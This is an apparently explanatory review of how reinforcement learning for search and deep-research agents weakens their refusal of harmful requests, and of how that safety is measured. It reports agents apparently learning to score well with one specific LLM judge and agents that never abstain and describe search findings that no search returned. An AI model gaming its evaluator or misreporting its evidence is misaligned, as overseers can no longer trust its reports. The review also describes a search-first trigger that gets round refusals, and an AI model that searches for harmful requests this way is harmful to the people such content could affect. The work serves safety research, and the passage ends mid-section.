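# Safety rewards in reinforcement learning of search and deep-research agents

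## How search agents are trained and how their safety is measured

A search agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that writes its own search queries and reads the results, over one or more rounds, before answering. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a question, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The standard reward depends almost entirely on whether the final answer is correct. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) and *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) both report that this training leaves agents less safe with harmful requests than the models they started from. One response is to add safety rewards, which are extra terms in the score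 that favour safe answers or queries, or penalise unsafe ones.

Search agents grew out of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents once and the model answers from them. In that design, the model cannot refine the query when the first results are irrelevant (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*). Early search agents learned to do so from hand-written prompts or by imitating example searches. Reinforcement learning needs no example searches, because the model learns by trial and error which searches lead to right answers.

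### One rollout, from question to answer

Much of this work builds on a training method from March 2025, when *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained open models from the Qwen2.5 family to search by rewarding only correct answers. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, also trains a model to mix reasoning with searching, and gives it no worked examples.

A Search-R1 prompt contains a question and instructions to reason first, put any search query between two markers, and put the final answer between two others. When the model closes a query, the program pauses it, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds the top three passages to the text, and then the model continues. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a line telling it to rethink. The attempt ends when the model answers or has taken four actions. A rollout is the full record of the attempt,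 including the reasoning, queries, retrieved text and answer.

In one published rollout, the question is in what city and state the singer behind a perfume called Curious was born. A comparison model, which Jin and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine, guesses Beyoncé and answers Houston. The search agent looks up the perfume and finds a passage naming Britney Spears. It then searches for her birthplace and gets a passage that mentions McComb, Mississippi. That is enough to answer the question, but the agent runs a third search, on McComb's location, before giving the correct answer. Jin and colleagues interpret the last search as the agent checking its answer.

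### The reward and the objective

The reward for that rollout is 1. Search-R1 scores answers by exact match (EM), which is 1 if the answer equals the reference answer after normalisation (ignoring differences such as capital letters and punctuation) and 0 otherwise. "Houston" earns 0, and so would "McComb" without the state. The score depends only on the answer, not on the quality of the reasoning or what the agent searched for.

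Training then looks for the model settings θ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x;R)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x;R)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x;R)\big]$$

Here x is a question from the training set D, y is a rollout the model π_θ produces with the search engine R, and r is the reward. The first part is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the probabilities the model assigns to its own text move away from those of a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it was before training. The number β sets the weight of this penalty, and Jin and colleagues use 0.001.

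The KL penalty is the only part of the objective that compares the trained model with the original, so it is the only part that could preserve the original model's refusals. But it applies only to rollouts on the training questions. If those are all trivia, the penalty limits drift on trivia but doesn't directly limit it on other prompts.

A rollout also contains text that the model did not write. Without a correction, the update would change the probability of the retrieved Wikipedia passages as well as the model's own words, and changing the passages' probability does not teach the model to search. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so the model still reads them but they are left out of the loss. The 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.431 exact match over seven question sets with the mask and 0.343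 without it. Plain retrieval-augmented generation scored 0.304.

Other groups have changed the reward in small ways. Yang and colleagues give 1.0 for a correct answer in the right format and 0.2 or 0.3 for a wrong answer in the right format, depending on whether the search turned up the reference answer. A common alternative to exact match is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, so "McComb" alone would score about 0.67. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found that F1 did worse than exact match (0.391 against 0.422 on a 7-billion-parameter model) because the model tended to stop giving answers during training. A missing answer and a wrong one both score zero, so the reward did not favor attempting an answer. They fixed this by subtracting 0.1 from any rollout without a search and 0.1 from any rollout without an answer, which raised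 the score to 0.429. This fix is sensible for trivia, but it would also penalize a plain refusal, which contains neither a search nor an answer.

### PPO and GRPO

A reinforcement learning algorithm optimizes the objective by using rewards to update the model. Both of the usual algorithms use an advantage, which measures how much better or worse an attempt went than expected. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

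PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) uses a second, learned model to estimate the expected reward at each token of the rollout. To keep each update small, PPO divides the token's probability under the new model by its probability under the old one and clips the ratio. In Search-R1, moving a token's probability more than 20% from its old value in the favoured direction brings no further gain in the training objective.

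GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) drops the second model. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it as a variant of PPO that needs less memory. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and scores each one against the rest:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Search-R1 samples five rollouts per question. If they earn rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is √0.24, or about 0.49. Each correct rollout then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.4)/0.49 ≈ +1.22, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.4)/0.49 ≈ −0.82. The advantages sum to zero. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact values depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by four instead of five inside the square root gives +1.10 and −0.73.

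Two properties of this formula bear on safety. First, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a correct rollout gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts in its group are correct. Had only one of the five been correct, its advantage would have been +2.0 instead of +1.22. If all five earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. Second, the same book notes that GRPO gives every token in a completion the same advantage. If the perfume rollout were one of the two correct ones above, every word the agent wrote would get +1.22, including the unnecessary third query. A harmful query inside a successful rollout would get +1.22 too.

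Researchers have not settled whether PPO or GRPO works better for search. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO learns faster but that its reward can collapse after many steps, while PPO stays stable and ends up at a similar level. Xu and colleagues also rank GRPO as the least stable, but report similar final accuracies of 0.433 for GRPO, 0.422 for PPO and 0.437 for the older, simpler REINFORCE. Zhan and colleagues had to raise the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 to keep GRPO stable. PPO and GRPO agents in a safety comparison may therefore differ in more than the algorithm.

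### Where refusal comes from

This loop does not teach an agent to refuse harmful requests. The agent learns that earlier, during instruction tuning, when developers train a raw model to follow instructions and respond in ways people prefer. Yang and colleagues show that refusals carry over into search. When asked how to launder money, an instruction-tuned Qwen model declines and offers to explain the legal consequences instead. After search training, the model declines in much the same way and then searches for the consequences of money laundering.

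The search stage uses ordinary factual questions. Jin and colleagues train on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, as do Yang and colleagues. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. Neither dataset is meant to contain harmful requests, so the agent doesn't practice refusing them or get rewarded for it.

Jin and colleagues also train search agents from base models, which have had no instruction tuning and so have no trained refusals to lose. Their best 7-billion-parameter result (0.431) came from a base model, while the instruction-tuned version reached 0.385 with the same algorithm. The safety studies start from instruction-tuned models, which is the right choice for studying how search training weakens refusals.

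### Deep-research agents

A deep-research agent is a search agent that plans many steps of searching and writes a long report. *SurveyWeave* (2026) names the products of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity as the commercial examples and describes them as built for reports that draw on dozens of web pages. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) formally describes an agent that chooses at each step whether to plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise. Searching and reading bring in outside text, the other actions produce working notes, and the agent writes the report from all the accumulated text and notes. This requires more components than Search-R1, whose rollouts have to fit into 4,096 tokens. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) lists memory management as a separate component, alongside planning, gathering information and writing the answer.

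In training, *LiteResearcher* (2026) extends the same loop with an action that opens a web page and returns a summary fitted to the query. The agents in *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) can open a page and look for a keyword in it. They train on synthetic questions with deliberately vague details, so that answering takes a long search. Part of their reward comes from a rubric that takes citations into account.

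The core training method has changed less than the tools. *SOAR* (October 2026) still describes the existing approach as an answer-level reward minus a KL penalty, typically with GRPO. *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026) uses GRPO with outcome rewards and format penalties as its main baseline on deep-research benchmarks. Richer rewards now exist, but according to *STAMP* (2026) they are still given as one number spread evenly over all the agent's actions. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) reports a further problem, which is that a model may earn its reward by guessing from memory when the document collection lacks the evidence for a question.

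Researchers use the label "deep research" loosely. Xu and colleagues, for example, call Search-R1 a representative baseline for deep research, although its answers are a few words long. A safety result for such an agent may not apply to one that writes a twenty-page report.

### Measuring safety

In both safety studies, an agent receives harmful requests, and a second language model, called an LLM judge, grades its output using written scoring instructions.

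Zhan and colleagues use 1,732 requests from three collections. The hardest is WildTeaming, whose prompts wrap the request in role-play and other tricks. The judge first labels each answer safe or unsafe, with an instruction to choose unsafe when in doubt. If the answer is safe, the judge also scores its helpfulness from 1 to 4. A bare refusal gets 1, a reply that only educates the user about safety gets 2, a partial answer or a useful alternative gets 3, and a full answer gets 4. With S = 1 for safe and H for helpfulness, the two measures over N requests are

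$$\text{harmful rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}[S_i=0],\qquad \text{helpfulness of safe answers}=\frac{\sum_i H_i\,\mathbb{I}[S_i=1]}{\sum_i \mathbb{I}[S_i=1]}$$

The harmful rate and the helpfulness score have to be read together. An agent that refuses everything has a perfect harmful rate of 0 but the worst possible helpfulness score, 1. An agent can also have a respectable helpfulness score when most of its answers are unsafe, which is easier to miss. Before any search training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen agent scores 2.90 for helpfulness on WildTeaming, but that average covers only about an eighth of its answers, the ones the judge found safe.

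Yang and colleagues rate safety on three scales from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest, and convert the scores to 0–100. Refusal runs from a full answer without warnings to an explicit refusal to give any information. Answer safety measures how much harmful content the whole response contains, excluding the retrieved text. Search safety rates each query separately, based on whether it would bring up information on how to do harm. An agent that writes "I cannot help with that" and then searches for exactly what the user wanted would score well on refusal and badly on search safety. Such a search affects the harmful rate only if it makes the answer harmful, although Zhan and colleagues also label queries in a separate step.

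| Measure | Used by | Better when | Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful rate (0–100%) | Zhan and colleagues | lower | GPT-OSS-20B | same label on 89.1% of 192 answers |
| Helpfulness of safe answers (1–4) | Zhan and colleagues | higher | GPT-OSS-20B | rank correlation 0.50 (Kendall) |
| Refusal (0–100) | Yang and colleagues | higher | Prometheus-2 | rank correlation 0.88 (Spearman) |
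| Answer safety (0–100) | Yang and colleagues | higher | Prometheus-2 | rank correlation 0.82 (Spearman) |
| Search safety (0–100) | Yang and colleagues | higher | Prometheus-2 | rank correlation 0.86 (Spearman) |

Zhan and colleagues also tested two other models on the same 192 answers. Llama-Guard-4-12B, a widely used safety classifier, agreed with the human labels 78.1% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 94.3% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B is a reasonable compromise between accuracy and cost, but it gets about one label in nine wrong, which is too often to reliably distinguish a harmful rate of 1% from one of 4%.

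GPT-OSS-20B both judges the agents and supplies the reward when Zhan and colleagues train their safer agent, so the agent might learn to score well with this judge in particular. When they re-scored their 7-billion-parameter agents with Claude Sonnet 4, the safer agent remained far ahead, but its harmful rate on WildTeaming rose from 1.9% to 15.7%. Part of that rise reflects a stricter judge, since the untrained agent's rate also rose, from 83.9% to 91.2%. The safer agent's rise was nearly twice as large in percentage points, which is consistent with it having learned to score well with GPT-OSS-20B in particular. On StrongREJECT, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, the safer agent's rate rose less than the untrained agent's, by 5.7 points compared with 8.1. The large differences between agents therefore hold under both judges, but the very low harmful rates do not.

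Yang and colleagues had two people score 100 responses from a search-trained Qwen model. They had made the model search early so that the responses would be more varied than simple refusals. The judge came within one point of the human scores in 92% of cases for refusal, 82% for answer safety and 90% for search safety. One point on the original scale is 25 points after conversion, so individual scores are rough and averages are more reliable. When the judge and the human raters disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient. Its mean score for answer safety was 75, compared with the humans' 70. It tended to rate harmful content as safe when the wording was neutral, and it sometimes counted a model's decision to search again as a refusal. If the judge is lenient in general, the agents' published safety scores are somewhat too high.

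## How much refusal is lost when only correct answers are rewarded

To turn a chat model into a trained search agent, a developer gives it a search tool and then trains it with a reward for correct answers. Either step could weaken refusal, and comparing the original model with the finished agent doesn't show which one did. Zhan and colleagues tested their models after each step. In most of the smaller models, search access alone causes a large part of the loss. Utility-only training, which rewards correct answers and format and has no safety term, usually adds to it. The added loss ranges from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompts, though with one training algorithm the harmful rate went down.

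### Search access and training measured separately

Zhan and colleagues compare four versions of a model. The plain model answers from memory. With naive retrieval, a program uses the user's request as the search query and adds the results to the prompt. The untrained agent is the plain model with instructions on how to search and a limit of three searches. The trained agent is the same model after up to 300 steps of PPO on 79,168 trivia questions, with an exact-match reward and a small penalty for bad formatting. All searches run over the 2018 copy of Wikipedia with BM25, a keyword-based ranking method.

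Of the 1,732 harmful requests, 919 come from the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB), which pools prompts from several older collections. Another 313 come from StrongREJECT and 500 from WildTeaming. One RRB prompt is a request for a Reddit post on how to evade taxes in Istanbul. The table gives harmful rates in percent, averaged over three runs. Zhan and colleagues trained only the two smaller Qwen models.

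| Model | Prompts | Plain model | Naive retrieval | Untrained agent | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | RRB | 29.8 | 50.9 | 39.8 | 51.4 |
| | StrongREJECT | 31.3 | 70.4 | 52.7 | 63.5 |
| | WildTeaming | 87.0 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | RRB | 16.2 | 44.3 | 29.1 | 32.4 |
| | StrongREJECT | 14.3 | 51.0 | 27.3 | 36.3 |
| | WildTeaming | 81.7 | 87.3 | 83.9 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | RRB | 10.5 | 21.7 | 11.8 | – |
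| | StrongREJECT | 8.8 | 17.3 | 7.9 | – |
| | WildTeaming | 68.5 | 77.4 | 69.1 | – |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron, 8B | RRB | 5.9 | 9.9 | 12.7 | – |
| | StrongREJECT | 1.9 | 11.4 | 11.2 | – |
| | WildTeaming | 56.3 | 54.9 | 54.9 | – |

On RRB, the 7-billion-parameter model's harmful rate doubles from 16.2% to 32.4%, and about 80% of that increase comes from search access, before any training. The 3-billion-parameter model's increase is more evenly split, with 10.0 points from search access and 11.6 from training. Neither effect can raise the rate much on WildTeaming, because its role-play prompts already get harmful answers from the plain versions of both models more than 80% of the time.

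Search access hardly affects the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose rate rises by 1.3 points on RRB and falls slightly on StrongREJECT. Factors other than size also matter. The Mistral model is the safest of the four without search, but search raises its rate on StrongREJECT from 1.9% to 11.2%.

In all three Qwen models, naive retrieval is more harmful than the untrained agent. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the agent's ability to skip the search, whereas naive retrieval always adds documents. If they are right, an untrained agent is safer partly because it sometimes doesn't search, and training that makes it search more often would remove some of that protection.

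The effect of training on the 7-billion-parameter model is less certain than the effect of search access. The training effect on RRB is 3.3 points, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.5 points across runs. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, training raised the rate from 32.0% to 34.5% on RRB, from 35.4% to 40.6% on StrongREJECT, and by 0.3 points on WildTeaming. The rate rose on all three sets, but only the StrongREJECT increase is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The 3-billion-parameter model's increase on RRB is many times larger than that variation.

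Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COMPASS*, repeated the comparison with their own PPO training and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They kept the same prompt sets and a BM25 search of Wikipedia. For Qwen2.5-7B on RRB, they report harmful rates of 24.7% for the plain model, 37.3% for the untrained agent and 44.4% for the trained agent. With Qwen3-Max as the judge, the rates are 22.0%, 44.5% and 50.7%. Changing the judge shifts the rates by up to 7.2 percentage points but leaves their order the same.

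Their second model, Llama-3.1-8B, starts at 10.2% on RRB, rises to only 16.4% with search access, and then jumps to 49.1% after training. On StrongREJECT it goes from 4.8% to 10.2% to 22.5%. Training causes most of the increase in Llama, while search access causes most of it in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A model that stays safe with a search tool may therefore not stay safe after search training.

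Some of the lost refusals were unnecessary. Zhan and colleagues gave their 7-billion-parameter agents 300 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of legitimate requests that sound harmful. The untrained agent refused 5.4% of them and the PPO agent 1.0%, while the helpfulness of safe answers rose from 3.49 to 3.62. Utility-only training seems to make this agent refuse less in general, which helps on these prompts but makes the agent less safe on harmful ones.

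### The effect of search access in untrained models

Other studies find the same effect of search access with different tools and models. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with and without retrieval. On one of its two sets of harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% of requests on its own, 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with a web search agent. The refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell less, from 96% to 85% with Wikipedia and 89% with a web search agent. Adding safety instructions to the prompts raised the Qwen web agent's refusal rate only to 77%.

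Yu and colleagues also varied how much a Llama agent retrieved. Retrieving a single document caused most of the drop in refusals, and retrieving ten documents per search over four rounds lowered refusals only slightly further. Better search queries raised the share of relevant documents found from 16.8% to 49.7% but made little difference to safety. Retrieval didn't measurably change the safety score on 250 harmless prompts, so the loss of safety is specific to harmful or biased requests.

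They claim in their summary that retrieval agents often behave less safely than "uncensored" models, whose refusal mechanism has been deliberately removed. That claim fits their results on biased prompts better than their results on harmful ones. The uncensored Qwen model refuses only 6% of the harmful prompts above, while the least safe Qwen agent refuses 55%.

The content a tool returns can still matter a great deal. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven untrained models a harmful request and the address of a web page chosen to help with it, then let each model decide whether to fetch the page. Qwen2.5-7B fetched it for 69.6% of the harmful requests, compared with 99.3% when the user only asked for a summary of the same page. Once it had fetched the page, 78.2% of its answers were harmful. This is consistent with the finding about better search queries,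 because Yu and colleagues measured retrieval on a fact-checking dataset, where more relevant documents aren't more dangerous.

The effect also appears in models that handle images as well as text. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that, on three sets of prompts, these models refuse harmful requests less often with tools than without them. Showing the model the original request and image again before its final answer restores some of the refusals.

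### Unsafe queries and unsafe answers

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether harmful answers go together with unsafe searches, sorting each agent's answers by whether the agent had made no search, only safe searches or at least one unsafe search. On RRB and StrongREJECT, the share of harmful answers was lowest without a search and highest with an unsafe one. Across all agents, the correlation between unsafe searching and harmful answers was 0.75. The pattern weakens or partly reverses on WildTeaming, where the prompts often draw harmful answers without any search.

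After training, the 7-billion-parameter agent searches more often, and more of its searches are unsafe. It searches on 72.8% of RRB prompts and 62.5% of WildTeaming prompts. Shen and colleagues counted steps instead and found little change in the same model, which averaged 4.99 steps on RRB before training and 4.92 after. An agent can search on more prompts without taking more steps on average, so both results could be right.

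Such a correlation doesn't show that unsafe queries cause the harmful answers, because an agent willing to help with a request will probably both search for it and answer it. Zhan and colleagues' results with a filter suggest that this willingness explains much of the correlation. When they blocked every search that a judge labelled unsafe, the trained agent's harmful rate fell only from 32.4% to 30.5% on RRB and from 36.3% to 31.1% on StrongREJECT. Shen and colleagues applied a similar filter to their untrained Qwen agent, and the rate on RRB fell from 37.3% to 32.2%. Most of the harmful answers therefore don't depend on an unsafe search going through.

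### When the agent has to search before it can refuse

In a study by Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), first released as *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Is Unsafe*, refusals from instruction tuning largely survive search training when the agents face ordinary harmful requests. The study uses 299 single-sentence requests from four public collections. With Wikipedia search, the trained Qwen2.5-7B agent scores 92.5 out of 100 for refusal, compared with 91.8 for the instruction-tuned model it started from. Llama-3.2-3B scores 97.1 after training and 96.2 before. Agents trained from base models, which never learned to refuse, score only 38.5 and 31.0.

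Yang and colleagues use a trigger that makes the model begin its response with a search, before it can refuse. This lowers the trained Qwen agent's search safety from 72.3 to as low as 22.7, a relative drop of 68.6%. With the trigger, its queries tend to repeat the harmful request, whereas without it they are often about legal consequences or prevention.

That percentage compares the trained agent with itself, so it mostly measures the trigger. To isolate the effect of training, the comparison has to be with the starting model under the same kind of trigger:

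| Model | Condition | Refusal | Answer safety | Search safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | starting model, no trigger | 91.8 | 92.5 | – |
| | trained agent, no trigger | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.3 |
| | starting model, searches first | 75.3 | 74.8 | 37.0 |
| | trained agent, searches first | 71.8 | 65.4 | 22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | starting model, no trigger | 96.2 | 96.9 | – |
| | trained agent, no trigger | 97.1 | 96.2 | 41.3 |
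| | starting model, searches first | 79.2 | 78.1 | 22.5 |
| | trained agent, searches first | 74.0 | 73.2 | 12.6 |

The starting Qwen model also searches unsafely when it has to search first, with a safety score of 37.0. Training lowers that score by about 14 points, or about 8 if the comparison uses another version of the trigger, with which the trained agent scores 29.4. In Llama, training lowers the score by about 10 points, or 15 if the comparison uses a separate test in which the starting model scored 27.6. Refusal differs between the starting and trained models by only 3.5 points in Qwen and 5.2 in Llama. Training makes the queries more harmful, but by much less than the 68.6% figure suggests, and it affects written refusals less.

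The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, gives a larger drop in search safety, 82.4%. That number comes from the first version of the study, which divided each drop by the gap between the trained agent's score and that of an agent trained from a base model. The current version divides by the trained agent's own score. Yang and colleagues also report in the ICML abstract that the loss appears after as few as 50 training steps.

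Llama's average score of 41.3 without the trigger is an imprecise estimate because it is based on few searches. The agent usually refuses outright, and the first version of the study reported only 23 Wikipedia searches over the 299 requests.

Forcing the trained Qwen agent to search ten times in a row lowers its refusal score to 61.7 and its answer safety to 50.9. Yang and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on the damage, since the most effective way to force the searches requires control over the model's response as well as the prompt. Llama's later searches become safer during the ten rounds, but its answers are still less safe than after a single forced search, and the first few harmful results seem to be enough to cause this.

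Larger models are vulnerable too. In a test with web search and GRPO training, the trigger lowered the 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent's refusal score from 96.0 to 80.8 and its search safety from 51.0 to 31.5. Even without the trigger, the 14-billion-parameter agent scored only 22.8 for search safety, though it would seem very safe if judged only by its refusal score of 94.5.

Nawal and colleagues found that models without search training also wrote refusals while still calling the tool, in 33.6% of their tool calls for harmful requests. Refusing in text and declining to search are partly separate behaviours, and search training can weaken one more than the other.

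### Whether refusal falls without a trigger

Zhan et al. and Shen et al. both find that trained agents answer ordinary harmful requests less safely than the plain model, but Yang et al. find almost no change. Their Qwen agent's answer safety drops from 92.5 to 89.5 with Wikipedia and from 95.0 to 91.0 with web search. These drops may be noise, because the starting model's refusal score differs by four points between the two settings and they trained each agent only once.

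Differences in the prompts can explain some of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues use short, direct requests, which an instruction-tuned model can easily recognise and refuse, while WildTeaming prompts disguise the request. But StrongREJECT prompts are also plainly worded, and on them the 7-billion-parameter model's harmful rate rises from 14.3% for the plain model to 36.3% for the trained agent.

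Zhan and colleagues' judge is strict in doubtful cases and Yang and colleagues' tends to be lenient, but this difference probably isn't enough to explain the gap in results either. If 22 more answers in every hundred became harmful, as on StrongREJECT, and the lenient judge lowered each one's score from 100 to only 25, the average would still fall by about 16 points. Yang and colleagues observed a fall of 3 or 4.

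The instructions to the model may matter more. Zhan and colleagues tell every version of the model to support "ANY user instruction", while Yang and colleagues only ask it to answer the given question. The plain model gets the stronger wording too, so the wording alone can't explain the difference between the plain model and the agent. But it could weaken the model's refusals enough that a search or some training leads it to answer.

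The retriever is a less likely cause. Yang and colleagues search Wikipedia by meaning instead of keywords, and they also test Google results. Their scores are similar with Wikipedia and the web, so changing the Wikipedia search method should not matter much. Testing both groups' agents on both sets of prompts, with the same instructions and the same judge, would separate these explanations. For now, the loss on ordinary requests is well supported in Zhan and colleagues' setup and less certain outside it.

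### Whether GRPO does more damage than PPO

The two groups also disagree about whether GRPO or PPO damages safety more. Yang and colleagues find that GRPO does. Zhan and colleagues find the opposite, having trained a second 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO and no safety reward. Its harmful rate on RRB is 23.0%, compared with 29.1% for the untrained agent and 32.4% for the PPO agent. The order is the same on WildTeaming and on StrongREJECT, where the rates are 20.0% for the GRPO agent, 27.3% for the untrained agent and 36.3% for the PPO agent. The GRPO agent is about as accurate as the PPO agent on trivia, so learning less doesn't explain its lower harmful rates. It is still more harmful than the plain model on RRB and StrongREJECT.

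Each group tested both algorithms with the same prompts, judge and retriever, so those choices can explain the reversal only if they affect the two algorithms differently. Differences in the training settings are a more likely explanation.

One difference between the studies is the weight of the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. Zhan and colleagues weight it five times as heavily for GRPO as for PPO, while Yang and colleagues use the same low weight, 0.001, for both. A stronger penalty could explain why Zhan and colleagues' GRPO agent lost less refusal than their PPO agent, but not why it became safer than the model it started from. The GRPO agent's safe answers score lower for helpfulness on RRB than the untrained agent's (2.29 versus 2.52), so it may be giving more bare refusals or less informative answers.

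Yang and colleagues also differ from Zhan and colleagues in rewarding searches. They give a small bonus for a search that turns up the reference answer. Their required format also includes a search, so a correct answer without one receives a reward of 0.8 instead of 1.0.

GRPO can greatly magnify such small bonuses. If all five rollouts for a question are wrong but one retrieved the reference answer in its search, that rollout gets a reward of 0.3 and the others get 0.2. The mean is 0.22 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the rollout's advantage is (0.3 − 0.22)/0.04 = +2.0, the same as a single correct answer among four wrong ones would get under exact match. PPO doesn't rescale rewards within a group, so the bonus stays small next to the reward for a correct answer. GRPO may therefore have given Yang and colleagues' agents a stronger incentive to search. The researchers also allowed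 the GRPO agents four rounds of search in training and the PPO agents only two. Neither study tested these differences separately.

Finally, Zhan and colleagues count harmful answers to ordinary requests, while Yang and colleagues focus on the queries an agent writes when it has to search first. Both findings would be correct if a GRPO agent refused more often but wrote worse queries when made to search.

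## Why rewarding correct answers can weaken refusal

Search training uses trivia questions, so the agent never loses reward for refusing a harmful request. If its refusals weaken, the cause must be something it learned from harmless questions. The agent may apply habits that the reward encourages, such as always answering and always searching, to harmful requests. Training may also change how the model represents a search query internally. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code with similar rewards seems to weaken refusal much less, so rewarding correct answers probably doesn't fully explain the effect.

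### Refusals and non-answers under the reward

Yang and colleagues score each rollout on correctness and format. The format is valid if reasoning comes first, then a search, then an answer between two markers.

| Rollout on a training question | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, valid format | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, invalid format | 0.8 |
| Wrong answer, valid format, reference answer in the search results | 0.3 |
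| Wrong answer, valid format, reference answer not in the results | 0.2 |
| Wrong answer, invalid format | 0.1 |
| No answer, invalid format | 0.0 |

A plain refusal such as "I cannot help with that" involves no search and no marked answer, so it would earn 0. If the agent put the same sentence between the answer markers, it would count as a wrong answer and earn 0.1, or 0.2 if the agent searched first. The reward therefore favours searching first even when the agent refuses, and an agent that learned to do this would fetch documents about a harmful request before deciding whether to refuse it.

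On trivia, the agent is more likely to write "I don't know" than to refuse, but both receive the same reward. Suppose four of five rollouts for a hard question give wrong answers in valid format and receive 0.2 each, while the fifth consists only of "I don't know" and receives 0. The mean reward is 0.16 and the standard deviation is 0.08. GRPO then assigns each wrong answer an advantage of +0.5 and the honest non-answer −2.0, so the update makes wrong answers more likely even though no rollout was correct.

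With exact match alone, all five rollouts would earn 0 and the agent would learn nothing from them. But over many questions, exact match also favours guessing, because a guess is sometimes right and a non-answer never is. This pressure isn't always strong enough to matter. Xu and colleagues' agents drifted towards giving no answer even though they were trained with F1, which favours guessing too.

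Outcome rewards also encourage searching. *SAAS* (2026) reports that they can cause severe over-searching, in which an agent looks up things it already knows. Adding a fixed penalty for each search lowered accuracy, and training collapsed at around step 250, apparently because the agent stopped searching even when it needed to. The right amount of searching also changes during training, as the model becomes able to answer more questions from memory.

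Over-searching could explain part of the safety loss, since agents give fewer harmful answers to plainly worded requests when they don't search. After utility-only training, Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent searches on 68.6% of StrongREJECT prompts, all of which are harmful.

### Evidence from unanswerable questions

Search-trained agents rarely admit that they can't answer a question, even when no answer is available. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) took 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA and removed the passages that answered them from a Wikipedia index. They then tested seven agents, including Search-R1, on these questions without further training.

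With the ordinary search tool, Search-R1 never abstained from answering. It answered 94.2% of the Natural Questions items and 97.0% of the HotpotQA items incorrectly, and answered nearly all the others correctly from memory. Chandradevan and colleagues then made the tool return a message that it had found no reliable results. After this change, Qwen3-8B's abstention rate rose from 15.2% to 90.7% on Natural Questions and from 12.3% to 97.3% on HotpotQA, while Search-R1's stayed below 1%.

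Search-R1 searched more instead of abstaining, and its average on Natural Questions rose from 2.9 searches to 4.6. In 72% of its wrong attempts, its reasoning described findings that no search had returned. Adding a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" raised its abstention rate to only 5.1% and 4.0% on the two sets.

Chandradevan and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the exact-match reward, which never gave credit for "unknown". They may be right, but their comparison doesn't isolate the reward, because they did not test Qwen2.5-7B, the model Search-R1 starts from, before its search training. Two newer commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, also abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions after the message. Their low abstention rate is easier to justify, because they answered 39% of the questions correctly from memory.

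A before-and-after comparison in mathematics gives more direct evidence. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning can reduce refusals on unanswerable problems by more than 80%. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, the model kept much more of its ability to refuse them, with little loss of accuracy on solvable ones. This suggests that the drop in refusals comes from the choice of training problems rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

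Refusing for lack of information and refusing because a request is harmful are separate abilities, and a model can lose one but keep the other. The reward in the table above penalises non-answers, yet Yang and colleagues' trained Qwen agent still refuses short, direct harmful requests about as often as the model it started from. The results on unanswerable questions therefore show that a reward can remove a kind of refusal that comes up in training, but not that the effect spreads to harmful requests, which don't come up in training.

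### Queries that repeat the request

Yang and colleagues propose, more specifically, that refusal weakens because the reward reinforces queries that closely follow the user's wording. One of their test questions is who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where Martín Ramírez Pech's party operates. The trained agent searches for who Ramírez Pech is and what his party is, and then for who won the 2018 election in Mexico. Most of the words in both queries come from the question, and the agent gets the right answer.

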